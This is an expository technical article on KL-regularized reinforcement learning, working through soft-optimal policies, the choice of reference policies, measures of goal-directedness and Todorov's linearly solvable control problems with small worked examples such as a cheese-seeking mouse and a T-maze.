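# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as information-constrained control, and what its penalties say about goals

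## Policies, rewards and the cost of information

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to collect reward while penalizing departures from some reference behaviour. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. It is measured in bits when the logarithm has base two and in nats when the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Robotics researchers use such a penalty to keep training steady, economists use it to model consumers with limited attention, and developers of language models use it to keep a fine-tuned model close to the model they started from. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces one formula through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning to language-model fine-tuning, where researchers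 largely rediscovered it.

After training, anyone with access to the policy and the reference can compute the KL penalty, in nats, for the difference between them. Whether a large penalty is a sign that the policy is pursuing a goal depends on what contributes to it.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking an action in a state, and probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the state that comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the total reward that it collects in an episode, in expectation:

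J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected reward still to come from state s onward. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, take as the starting point for their own theory:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′) ], where the inner sum runs over next states s′

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-step MDP with two states and two actions. A mouse stands at the centre of a small grid, with a block of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and steps left or right. Utility, which serves as the reward, is +1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not. The expected return is 1 for a mouse that always steps toward the cheese, 0 for one that steps at random, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for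 one that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is before anyone sees the outcome:

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

A 50/50 choice between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or one bit. An 80/20 choice has an entropy of 0.500 nats, and a policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of zero.

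The KL divergence of p from q is the expected log-ratio of the two, with the expectation taken under p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

For an 80/20 choice against a fair one, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. In coding terms, it is the average extra message length per action when actions from p are recorded in a code designed for q. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, since the divergence of the fair choice from the 80/20 one is 0.223 nats. When q is uniform over k actions, KL(p‖q) equals log k − H(p), which is how far the entropy of p falls below its maximum. The divergence is infinite if p ever takes an action to which q gives probability zero. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) criticizes this last property, showing three policies at visibly different distances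 from a reference that all have infinite divergence.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between state and action it is

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

where H(A|S) is the entropy of the action that remains once the state is known. For the 80% mouse, the action viewed without the state is a fair choice (0.693 nats), and 0.500 nats of uncertainty remain after seeing the cheese, so I(S;A) is 0.193 nats. For a mouse that always steps left it is zero, because its action carries no trace of where the cheese was.

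### The objective

A KL-regularized method maximizes return minus a price times a quantity of information:

J(π) − α · E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ]

Here π0 is the reference policy, such as a uniformly random policy or a pretrained model. The information cost of π is the expected sum of divergences over an episode. The information price α is the reward given up per nat. The soft-optimal policy is the one that maximizes the whole expression.

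Papers use different symbols for the coefficient that multiplies the KL penalty. Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* uses α for it, while *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses α for its inverse. Language-model papers often use β for the coefficient, but much of the physics-inspired literature uses β for the inverse. A reader comparing values across papers should check whether each one multiplies the KL penalty or divides it.

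### Solving a single step

With one state and one choice the problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ that holds the probabilities to a sum of one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − α( log( π(a)/π0(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(a) leaves log π0(a) + r(a)/α plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the soft-optimal policy:

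π⋆(a) = π0(a) exp( r(a)/α ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π0(a) exp( r(a)/α )

The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. KL divergence is strictly convex in π, so the objective is strictly concave and this solution is its only maximizer, as *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) notes in its derivation.

Dymetman reaches the same result without calculus, and his route yields more. The definition of π⋆ rearranges to r(a) = α log( π⋆(a)/π0(a) ) + α log Z. Averaging this over the actions of any policy π and subtracting α KL(π‖π0) gives

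E[r] − α KL(π‖π0) = α log Z − α KL(π‖π⋆)

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is optimal, and the best attainable value is α log Z = α log Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/α). Every other policy falls short of this value by exactly α times its divergence from π⋆. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this identity at each state in its theory of how much data such learning needs.

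The mouse faces one such problem in each state. With a fair reference, its soft-optimal chance of stepping toward the cheese is 1/(1 + exp(−2/α)). MacDermott and colleagues find that the 80% mouse corresponds to an inverse price of ln 2, which makes α about 1.443 per nat, or exactly one unit of utility per bit. Other prices give other mice:

| Price α (per nat) | Chance of stepping toward the cheese | Return | Information cost (nats) | Return minus α times cost |
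|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1.443 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.193 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.603 | 0.663 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The mouse that always steps left illustrates the loss formula. At α = 1.443, its return is 0 and its penalty is one bit, so it scores −1, which is 1.322 below the optimum of 0.322. Its divergence from the soft-optimal policy is ln(1/0.8) when the cheese is on the left and ln(1/0.2) when it is on the right, or 0.916 nats on average. Multiplying this average by α gives the 1.322 shortfall.

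Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, work out the limiting cases. As α grows, the penalty outweighs the reward, so π⋆ returns to π0 and the optimal value falls to the average reward under π0. As α approaches zero from above, π⋆ concentrates on the action with the highest reward, and the value rises to that reward. If several actions tie for best, π⋆ divides between them in proportion to their probabilities under π0. For negative α, the formula favours actions with low reward, and it picks the worst one as α approaches zero from below.

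The rewards and α affect the solution only through the ratio r(a)/α, so doubling every reward changes the policy in the same way as halving α. A published value of α is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy.

### A price or a budget

Instead of charging for information, a designer can cap it: maximize return subject to an information cost of at most C nats. For a single decision the two formulations have the same solutions. Take any policy π whose return equals that of π⋆. Writing the identity above for both policies and subtracting, the returns and the α log Z terms cancel, and what remains is

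KL(π‖π0) = KL(π⋆‖π0) + KL(π‖π⋆)

Dymetman presents the optimality of π⋆ as a Pythagorean theorem. Among policies with the same average reward, π⋆ has the smallest KL divergence from π0, and no policy with the same divergence has a higher average reward. He also proves that any average reward strictly between the worst and the best can be reached with some penalty coefficient, which is negative if the target is below the average under π0. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) adds that expected utility rises strictly as the coefficient falls, so each coefficient gives a different expected utility.

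Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, states that the problem with an information penalty is the Lagrangian dual of the problem with an information cap, and that the penalty coefficient is the multiplier on the cap. This coefficient therefore equals the marginal return per nat. Near the 80% mouse, an extra hundredth of a nat raises the return by about 0.014. Bhandari's proposition has the information used decreasing as the inverse of the coefficient rises, but the table shows that the information used increases.

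A cap is equivalent to a penalty only if it is tight enough to constrain the policy. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves, for a related language-model problem, that a binding cap has a matching penalty, while a cap looser than the unconstrained optimum requires corresponds to no penalty. The perfect mouse uses 0.693 nats, so a cap of one nat does not constrain it.

A fixed penalty coefficient and a fixed information budget still behave differently when something else, such as the reward, changes. If the cheese becomes worth ±2 instead of ±1, a mouse with a fixed coefficient of 1.443 moves from 80% to 94%. A mouse with a fixed budget of 0.193 nats stays at 80%, while the coefficient implied by its budget doubles.

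### Reasons to charge for information

The best-developed argument is that deciding takes resources. Expected utility theory assumes an agent that finds the best action however long the search takes. Theories of bounded rationality, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, describe agents with limited resources for that search. Ortega and Braun start from the physics of a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, which is also the amount of information this fixes about its position. Putting a coin, a door or a train into a chosen state also fixes information, but the energy needed per bit differs. The coefficient α plays the role of this energy per bit.

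They then argue from axioms instead of physics. If the cost of narrowing down possibilities depends only on their probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is greater for less probable outcomes, then it must be a constant times −log p, where p is the outcome's probability. These axioms are modest, but the result depends heavily on additivity, and divergences other than KL are possible. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) builds the same kind of agent from several of these divergences and finds that only the KL version, averaged over situations, gives Shannon's mutual information.

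Ortega and colleagues interpret the KL penalty more concretely, as search. An agent draws an action from π0, accepts it with probability exp((r(a) − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions follow π⋆ exactly. At α = 1.443, the mouse always accepts a step toward the cheese and accepts a step away one time in four, so it needs 1.6 draws on average. Splitting an option into many finer ones with the same rewards doesn't change the average number of draws, but it would make an exhaustive search longer.

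KL divergence corresponds only loosely to search effort. The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470 nats, but the mouse's KL divergence is only 0.193. The other 0.277 is the average difficulty of getting the particular action accepted, which is part of utility in the theory. A neural network also typically runs the same computation for an action whether its divergence from π0 is large or small. Search is therefore only an analogy for what a trained network does, and its KL divergence does not measure the number of operations it performs.

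The theory also does not require the agent to weigh the cost. Ortega and colleagues reject the idea of an agent that does so, because reasoning about the cost of its reasoning would incur a further cost, and so on without end. Their agent tries to maximize utility but runs out of resources before it finishes. To an outside observer, it appears to have maximized utility minus a cost, although it never represented that cost.

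Rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression, gives another reason for the penalty. Its central function, R(D), is the least information a description must carry about its source to keep the average error within D. Bhandari notes that for a Gaussian source and squared error, each halving of the tolerated error requires another half bit. Replacing descriptions with actions and error with lost reward gives a trade-off between return and information. Tishby and Polani consider living organisms, for which processing information takes substantial resources, and ask how much reward an organism can collect with a given bandwidth. In this version, the penalty is mutual information, and the reference is the agent's own average behaviour.

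Many people use the penalty without any such theory in mind. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, list among the penalty's origins a proposal from robot learning to limit the information lost when training updates a policy, which keeps each update close to behaviour that already works. When the reference policy is uniform, the penalty also keeps the policy trying varied actions for longer, which helps it explore. These are good engineering reasons to use the penalty, but they don't imply anything about what the nats mean after training.

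### Goal-directed structure

Suppose we know only that a trained mouse's policy has an information cost of 0.693 nats, measured relative to a fair choice between left and right. Exactly four policies have this cost: always stepping toward the cheese, always stepping away from it, always going left, and always going right. Their returns are 1, −1, 0 and 0, respectively.

Goal-directed structure is the part of a policy's behaviour that is explained by its effect on some goal. A policy can be predictable without having this structure. All four mice are perfectly predictable, but the left-goer and the right-goer act the same wherever the cheese is. These two have zero nats of mutual information with their surroundings, while the two that respond to the cheese have 0.693 nats. However, mutual information does not always identify goal-directed structure. If we add a lamp that shines red or blue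 at random, a mouse that goes left on red and right on blue also has 0.693 nats of mutual information with its surroundings, but its return is 0. Tishby and Polani distinguish relevant information, which affects future reward, from information that an agent could ignore without loss.

High reward is also distinct from goal-directedness. If there is cheese on both sides, every mouse receives a reward of 1, including one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues require a measure of goal-directedness to be zero for any utility that the policy cannot affect, and they prove that their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), meets this requirement. In the original set-up, a mouse that always steps away from the cheese has the worst possible return, but MEG gives it the same score as the best mouse because it tracks the cheese just as exactly. MacDermott and colleagues concede that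 one might prefer to count avoidance as negative, and they describe a change of sign that would do so.

The definition leaves the goal unspecified, and the left-going mouse perfectly achieves the goal of ending up on the left. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy one can construct an objective that it optimizes, so being optimal for some objective is not evidence of goal-directed structure. Anyone claiming such structure has to name the goal, or at least limit the candidates, before looking at the policy. Once a goal and a reference policy are fixed, we can ask how many of the 0.693 nats the policy needs for what it achieves on that goal, and how many it uses for something else.

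## Choosing the reference policy

The KL penalty is zero when a policy matches the reference, so choosing a reference means choosing which behaviour goes unpenalized. The formula for the soft-optimal policy holds for any reference and gives no reason to prefer one over another. The same trained policy can have a KL divergence of several nats from one reference and zero from another.

### Uniform random action

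With a uniform reference policy, a KL penalty of zero means that the policy acts at random in every state. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar et al., 2019) notes that this choice turns the KL penalty, up to a constant, into a bonus for entropy. A uniform reference suits a designer who has no prior idea which actions are useful. It is also the same for every policy, so the penalties of different policies are comparable if they share a set of actions.

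This cost mixes two properties of a policy. Let p(s) be the share of its steps that the policy spends in state s, p(a) its average action distribution over those steps, and u the uniform distribution. For every state and action,

log( π(a|s)/u(a) ) = log( π(a|s)/p(a) ) + log( p(a)/u(a) )

Averaging the left side over states and actions gives the information cost per step. The average of the first term on the right is the expected divergence of the policy from its own average, and Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, show that this is the mutual information between state and action. The last term averages to the divergence of p(a) from uniform. So

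cost per step = I(S;A) + KL( p(a) ‖ u )

I(S;A) is the part of the penalty due to the policy's dependence on the state. The other term measures habit, meaning how unevenly the policy uses its actions overall, and it is the entire penalty for the mouse that always goes left.

The habit term depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the mouse moves by pressing buttons, and someone adds a second button that also moves it left. The uniform reference now gives each button a probability of one third. When the cheese is on the right, a mouse that always moves correctly presses the only right button, and its habit term is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. When the cheese is on the left, the term is also 1.099 nats if the mouse always uses the same left button, but only ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, if it splits its presses evenly between the two.

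| Always-correct mouse | I(S;A) | Habit | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left button | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two left buttons, used equally | 0.693 | 0.059 | 0.752 |
| Two left buttons, only one used | 0.693 | 0.405 | 1.099 |

All three mice move identically and earn the same return. The extra button also changes the policy that training produces. At α = 1.443, the soft-optimal mouse with two buttons finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side. With the extra left button, it finds it 89% of the time on the left and 67% on the right, because the reference policy now goes left two thirds of the time.

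Designers often avoid this problem by choosing the actions by hand. In DMLab-30, a suite of first-person game environments, agents normally use a short list with more forward moves than backward ones, so that even random actions carry them away from the start. Galashov and colleagues replaced this list with a flat list of 648 actions and compared a uniform reference with three learned ones. All three learned references outperformed the uniform one. One of them received no information about the state, so it could learn only how often the agent took each action. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. With the original short list, learning a reference didn't help, presumably because its designers had already built the useful habits into it.

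### The policy's own average

The reference that received no state information was an approximation to p(a), the policy's own average action distribution. The identity above holds for any reference that ignores the state, and p(a) gives the smallest penalty of these because it removes the penalty for habit and leaves only I(S;A). A penalty of zero then means that the policy uses the same action probabilities in every state it visits. Archer and colleagues compare this to following a compass bearing without looking at the terrain. This reference suits measuring how much a policy responds to its surroundings, and the duplicated button does not affect it. Some methods also use this penalty in training.

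Taking the average requires choosing how to weight the states. Archer and colleagues criticize earlier measures that weight all states equally, because a policy may never visit some of them. They weight each state by how often the agent visits it before reaching its goal. In a five-by-five grid, they find that a near-optimal policy uses 5.42 bits to get from a corner to the centre, but a policy with the corner as its goal uses only 1.42 bits for the opposite journey. Both journeys take four moves, but an agent heading for a corner needs only two of the four directions, and the walls stop it from overshooting.

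A penalty measured against the agent's average policy can still be misleading, because it is larger for unusual moves than for common ones, however useful they are. When the goal is toward the lower right of the grid, most moves go down or right. Archer and colleagues report a penalty of 1.35 bits for the last step when the agent arrives from above and 3.22 bits when it arrives from below, although both steps lead straight to the goal. The opposite error is also possible, since a mouse that always went left would collect every reward with zero penalty if the cheese were always on the left.

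### Fixed references

When the reference is a fixed pretrained policy, a KL penalty of zero means that further training has not changed the behaviour in the states the policy visits. This is the right reference for finding out what training changed or for preserving existing skills, and it is the usual one for fine-tuning language models. However, it does not penalize goal-directed structure already in the pretrained policy. If the pretrained mouse steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, a mouse that always does so incurs a penalty of 0.223 nats, and one that always steps away incurs 1.609. Under a uniform reference, each would incur 0.693.

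Galashov and colleagues tried several pretrained references in simulated robotics. An expert policy with full access to the state greatly sped up the training of a new policy on the same task, but it did so by pulling the new policy toward an existing solution. They also transferred references from old tasks to a new one, in which a four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to a second target. A reference trained on pushing a box helped more than one trained only on walking to a target.

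In control problems, the reference can instead be the system's uncontrolled dynamics, meaning how it moves when nobody steers it. A penalty of zero then means no intervention. This is a sensible baseline where intervening takes effort, but the penalty is also zero for a system that drifts to its goal unaided.

### Defaults learned alongside the agent

A designer can also learn the reference, which many papers call a default policy, while training the agent. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) uses one default for several tasks. Each task has its own policy, which maximizes return plus an entropy bonus, minus a KL penalty for departing from the default. The default learns to imitate all the task policies, so in each state it approaches their average, weighted by how often each one visits that state. Each task policy learns from its own rewards while the penalty pulls it toward what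 has worked in other tasks.

A shared default is useful when the tasks call for similar behaviour. In one experiment, the tasks differed only in where the goal lay in a grid of two rooms joined by a corridor. The default learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, and the agent learned faster than one with a separate policy for each task. Teh and colleagues also tested several versions of Distral on 3D tasks against A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On eight mazes, Distral learned faster and reached higher scores than all the A3C baselines, and it also finished higher on four navigation tasks. On eight laser-tag levels, which had less in common, Distral was not significantly better than A3C trained separately on each level.

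A KL penalty of zero against such a default means that the task policies all behave alike in the states they share, but they may still all pursue the same goal. With only one task, the penalty is uninformative. Teh and colleagues note that the default can then copy the policy exactly, so the penalty falls to zero and, without the entropy bonus, the policy maximizes return. A mouse could learn to track the cheese perfectly and have no measured penalty. Adding or removing tasks also changes the default, so a reported penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the set of tasks.

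### Hiding the goal from the default

Galashov and colleagues keep the default from copying the agent by restricting its inputs. In their robotics experiments, the agent receives all the inputs, while the default typically receives only information about the body, such as joint angles, and nothing about the target. The default learns by imitating the agent. Since it cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the hidden information, it can at best learn the agent's average behaviour across them.

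Let D be what the default receives and G what is hidden from it. The split used for the uniform reference works again, now among situations with the same D:

cost per step = I(A;G|D) + E[ KL( p(a|D) ‖ π0(a|D) ) ]

Here I(A;G|D) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the hidden information reduces uncertainty about the action once D is known. The last term is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on I(A;G|D), as Galashov and colleagues show. The two are equal when the default exactly matches the average behaviour p(a|D). If the default is undertrained, part of the penalty comes from its errors.

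Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, describe a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at either end of the crossbar. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and knows which goal is active. It takes three steps up the stem and then one step left or right to the goal. With the two goals equally likely, its cost for the whole episode, in nats, divides as follows:

| Reference | Habit | Dependence on position | Dependence on goal | Total |
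|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.603 | 2.249 | 0.693 | 5.545 |
| Average action distribution | 0 | 2.249 | 0.693 | 2.942 |
| Default that receives position only | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Default that receives position and goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the default policy receives only position, the mouse's KL penalty is zero in the stem and 0.693 nats at the junction. Where the penalty is zero, the mouse behaves the same way whichever goal is active. Goyal and colleagues call places like the junction decision states, because the agent has to use its knowledge of the goal there. Of the reference policies in the table, the position-only default comes closest to isolating goal-directed structure, but only for a goal that the designer has named and varied.

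Galashov and colleagues plot the KL penalty for a four-legged robot walking to a series of targets. The penalty is low between targets and rises sharply near each one, where the robot has to stop and turn. The robot has to walk between targets to reach its goal, but doing so requires little beyond its ordinary walking. Default policies with restricted inputs sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and rewards were sparse, but had little or no effect with simple bodies or frequent rewards.

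InfoBot is designed to penalize I(A;G|S), where S is the current state and G is the goal. Goyal and colleagues pass the goal through an intermediate code and penalize the code's divergence from a fixed Gaussian distribution. This training penalty can be much larger than I(A;G|S), because the code carries at least as much information about the goal as the actions do, and comparing it with a fixed Gaussian adds a further gap. The penalty helped the agent generalize. After training on small rooms, the agent found an object in 81% of trials in larger rooms and 61% in the largest. Without the penalty, the same network succeeded in 44% and 24% of trials, and a standard agent in 56% and 36%.

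The penalty can also become a reward. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for revealing its goal through its actions when the observer is a partner, and penalize it for doing so when the observer is a rival. They estimate this information, I(A;G|S), by drawing a goal, running an episode and averaging over the steps the divergence between the policy and a default policy that ignores the goal. For observers who cannot see the agent's actions, they also consider I(S;G), the information that its positions give about its goal.

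The distinction between actions and positions matters in the T-maze if we make each arm three squares long. A mouse enters the left arm only if its goal is on the left, so once it is there, its position already identifies the goal. Its last two steps therefore add nothing to I(A;G|S), although both are aimed at the goal. Goyal and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues both write the default as an average over goals weighted by their overall probabilities. In the left arm, this default gives half its weight to what the mouse would do if its goal were on the right. If the mouse would then turn back, the penalty is 0.693 nats for each of the three steps, or 2.079 in total. This total no longer equals I(A;G|S), which requires weighting the goals by their probabilities given the state. It may still be better evidence of goal-directed structure, because it compares the mouse's behaviour with what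 it would do under another goal.

The penalty also depends on how much of the episode the default remembers. Suppose a mouse runs around a ring from a random starting point, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on its goal. A default that receives only the mouse's position cannot predict its direction, so the penalty over ten steps is 6.93 nats. A default that also receives the previous move can predict every move after the first, so the total is 0.693 nats. In general, the total penalty against the best goal-blind default that remembers the whole episode cannot exceed the entropy of the goal. With two equally likely goals, that limit is 0.693 nats, however many steps the agent takes.

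Even when the goal is removed from the default's inputs, the default may also be able to infer it from the inputs that remain. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) makes this point about policies that should not disclose private information. A policy without access to race may still receive a postcode that correlates with it. Similarly, a default that receives the direction in which a robot is leaning may be able to predict the robot's target, and the KL penalty then omits part of the robot's pursuit of that target. If the goal never changes, the default can learn it without receiving it as an input. A policy that pursues one fixed goal in every episode therefore has zero KL penalty against a well-trained goal-blind default, however single-mindedly it pursues that goal.

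### Distant goals

Even when goals vary and the default policy has no access to them, the penalty depends on how far away they are. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, study policies trained on recorded behaviour with hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent later reached as the goal it had been pursuing. They prove that the information such a goal gives about the current action never increases with the number of steps to the goal. Given the current state, the action can affect a distant state only through the states in between, so the distant state cannot contain more information about the action than an intermediate one does. The proof assumes that the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state.

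The information strictly falls when different paths merge. Zhou and colleagues give the example of placing three cubes, which an agent can do in six orders with the same final result. If each order is equally likely and each placement counts as one step, the arrangement after one placement gives ln 3, or 1.099 nats, of information about which cube came first. After two placements, either placed cube could have been first, so the information falls to 0.405 nats. The finished arrangement gives none, although the first placement was necessary to reach it. In the T-maze the two arms never merge, so lengthening them does not reduce the 0.693 nats at the junction.

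Zhou and colleagues also bound how far a KL-regularized policy can depart from goal-blind behaviour. The squared total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, squared) is on average at most

E[ΔQ²] / (8α²) + I(A;G|S)

where ΔQ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst available actions. When rewards are sparse and future rewards count for less, one action makes little difference to a distant goal, so ΔQ shrinks as well. A policy trained on distant goals may therefore stay close to goal-blind behaviour because its data and value estimates provide little reason to depart from it.

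Zhou and colleagues also found that this training made policies worse at reaching nearby goals. They gave each trained policy a sequence of close subgoals from a perfect planner to keep the test's difficulty fixed. Policies that imitated recorded actions did much worse when their training goals had been more distant, while reinforcement learning was more robust. The policies' sensitivity to small changes in the goal also fell relative to their sensitivity to small changes in the state. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this relative sensitivity is not an estimate of I(A;G|S), but it seems to matter for performance. When they trained policies to match the state sensitivity of a policy trained on short-range goals, success on a set of three-cube tasks rose from 4% to 30%.

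## Solving small problems exactly

In a task with many steps, the best action now depends on what the policy will do later, so the one-step formula for the soft-optimal policy needs the value of every state that could come next. The Bellman equation links these values, but for the best policy it contains a maximum over actions, which makes it nonlinear. Standard methods solve it iteratively. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) describes a class of problems in which a KL penalty gives the maximization a closed-form solution, leaving a system of linear equations, one for each state.

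### Choosing the next state

In Todorov's problems the agent picks the probabilities of the next state directly, instead of choosing an action that determines them. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s), and these uncontrolled dynamics serve as the reference. The agent replaces them with probabilities π(s′|s) of its own choosing and pays, at each step,

q(s) + KL( π(·|s) ‖ p(·|s) )

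Here q(s) is the cost of being in state s, which is the negative of the reward. Each nat of divergence adds one unit of cost. If each nat adds α units instead, we first divide the state costs by α. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without the penalty the agent would jump straight to the state with the lowest cost. The penalty also rules out any move that the uncontrolled system never makes, because the divergence would be infinite.

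In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. The uncontrolled coin is fair, but the agent can bias it. Heads has a state cost of 1 and tails has a state cost of 0. The one-step formula gives a probability of heads of exp(−1)/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.27. The expected state cost is 0.27 and the KL cost is 0.11, for a total of 0.38. The total is 0.50 if the agent leaves the coin fair, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it forces the coin to land tails every time.

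Penalizing next states instead of actions changes the penalty for some policies. Under the action penalty, the always-correct mouse with two left buttons incurred 1.099 nats if it used only one of them and 0.752 if it used both equally. Under the next-state penalty, which compares its movements with those of a mouse that presses buttons at random, it incurs 0.752 nats either way, because both left buttons lead to the same place. The divergence between two next-state distributions never exceeds the divergence between the action distributions that produce them.

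### Deriving the linear equation

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s until the agent reaches a terminal state. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min Σ π(s′|s) [ log( π(s′|s)/p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states and the minimum over all choices of π(·|s). Todorov defines the desirability of a state as

z(s) = exp(−v(s))

so a low cost to go means a high desirability. For given values v(s′), the minimization in each state is the one-step problem again, with −v(s′) as the reward and a price of 1. Its solution multiplies each uncontrolled probability by exp(−v(s′)), which is z(s′), and so tilts the agent's moves toward desirable states:

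π⋆(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s), with G(s) = Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The minimum itself is −log G(s). The Bellman equation therefore becomes v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), and exponentiating gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

In matrix form this is z = exp(−q)Pz, where P holds the uncontrolled transition probabilities and exp(−q) multiplies each row by its own factor. The cost of a terminal state determines its desirability, so the equations have a unique solution for the other states.

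Suppose a mouse lives on a chain of three squares, A, B and the goal. Each step that it spends at A or B costs 1. Without control, it stays at A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each, and from B it moves back to A or on to the goal with probability 1/2 each. The goal costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. Half of exp(−1) is 0.184, and the two equations are

z(B) = 0.184 ( z(A) + 1 )

z(A) = 0.184 ( z(A) + z(B) )

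They give z(B) = 0.192 and z(A) = 0.043. From B, the optimal mouse steps to the goal with probability 1/(1 + 0.043), or 0.96. From A, it moves to B with probability 0.192/(0.192 + 0.043), or 0.82. It is less careful at A because a mistake there wastes only a step, while a mistake at B also takes it further from the goal. Starting from A, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected steps | Information cost (nats) | Total cost |
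|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Optimal | 2.32 | 0.82 | 3.14 |
| Always toward the goal | 2 | 1.39 | 3.39 |

A computer can solve the equations directly or by iteration. Iteration starts with every desirability at 1 and repeatedly multiplies by exp(−q)P. On the chain, each round cuts the error to about 30% of its previous value. Todorov proves that the iteration always converges, and in simulations on random problems the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states. The direct method finds the optimum by solving a single linear system, whereas policy iteration, a standard method, solves one to evaluate each policy, improves that policy, and repeats.

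### Tests on larger problems

Finding the shortest path through a graph involves no randomness or information cost, but a linearly solvable problem can approximate it. In this problem, the uncontrolled agent wanders at random along the edges, and each step has a cost of ρ. From a node d steps from the destination, the lowest total cost is at least ρd, and at most ρd plus the information cost of following a shortest path. If ρ is larger than that information cost, dividing the total by ρ and rounding down gives exactly d. On the chain, square A is 2 steps from the destination. Dividing its total by ρ gives 3.14 when ρ = 1, which rounds down to 3, and 2.03 when ρ = 40, which rounds down to the correct distance.

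Todorov tried this on a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. He computed the distance from every node to one destination, with ρ = 40, and compared the results with those of dynamic programming adapted to the task. After rounding, every distance was correct, and the linear method was about five times faster. He had optimized both programs equally, but he left a thorough comparison with dedicated shortest-path algorithms for later.

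He then solved 500 random versions of the problem at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70. Low values produced rounding errors. At high values, some desirabilities became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, an error called underflow. A comfortable range in between produced neither error. The farthest routers in the first test were 15 steps away, so at ρ = 40 their desirability was around exp(−600), or 10⁻²⁶¹. At ρ = 50 it would be below 10⁻³²⁴, roughly the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can hold. Storing log z avoids the underflow, but the equation for log z is not linear.

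Most ordinary MDPs have a fixed menu of actions, each with its own price. To handle these, Todorov looks for state costs and uncontrolled dynamics under which every action on the menu has exactly its original cost:

q(s) + KL( p(·|s,a) ‖ p(·|s) ) = cost of action a in state s

He calls this an embedding. It requires solving one small linear system per state, although an exact embedding may not exist when a state has more actions than possible next states. After solving the embedded problem, he replaces each optimal choice with the closest available action.

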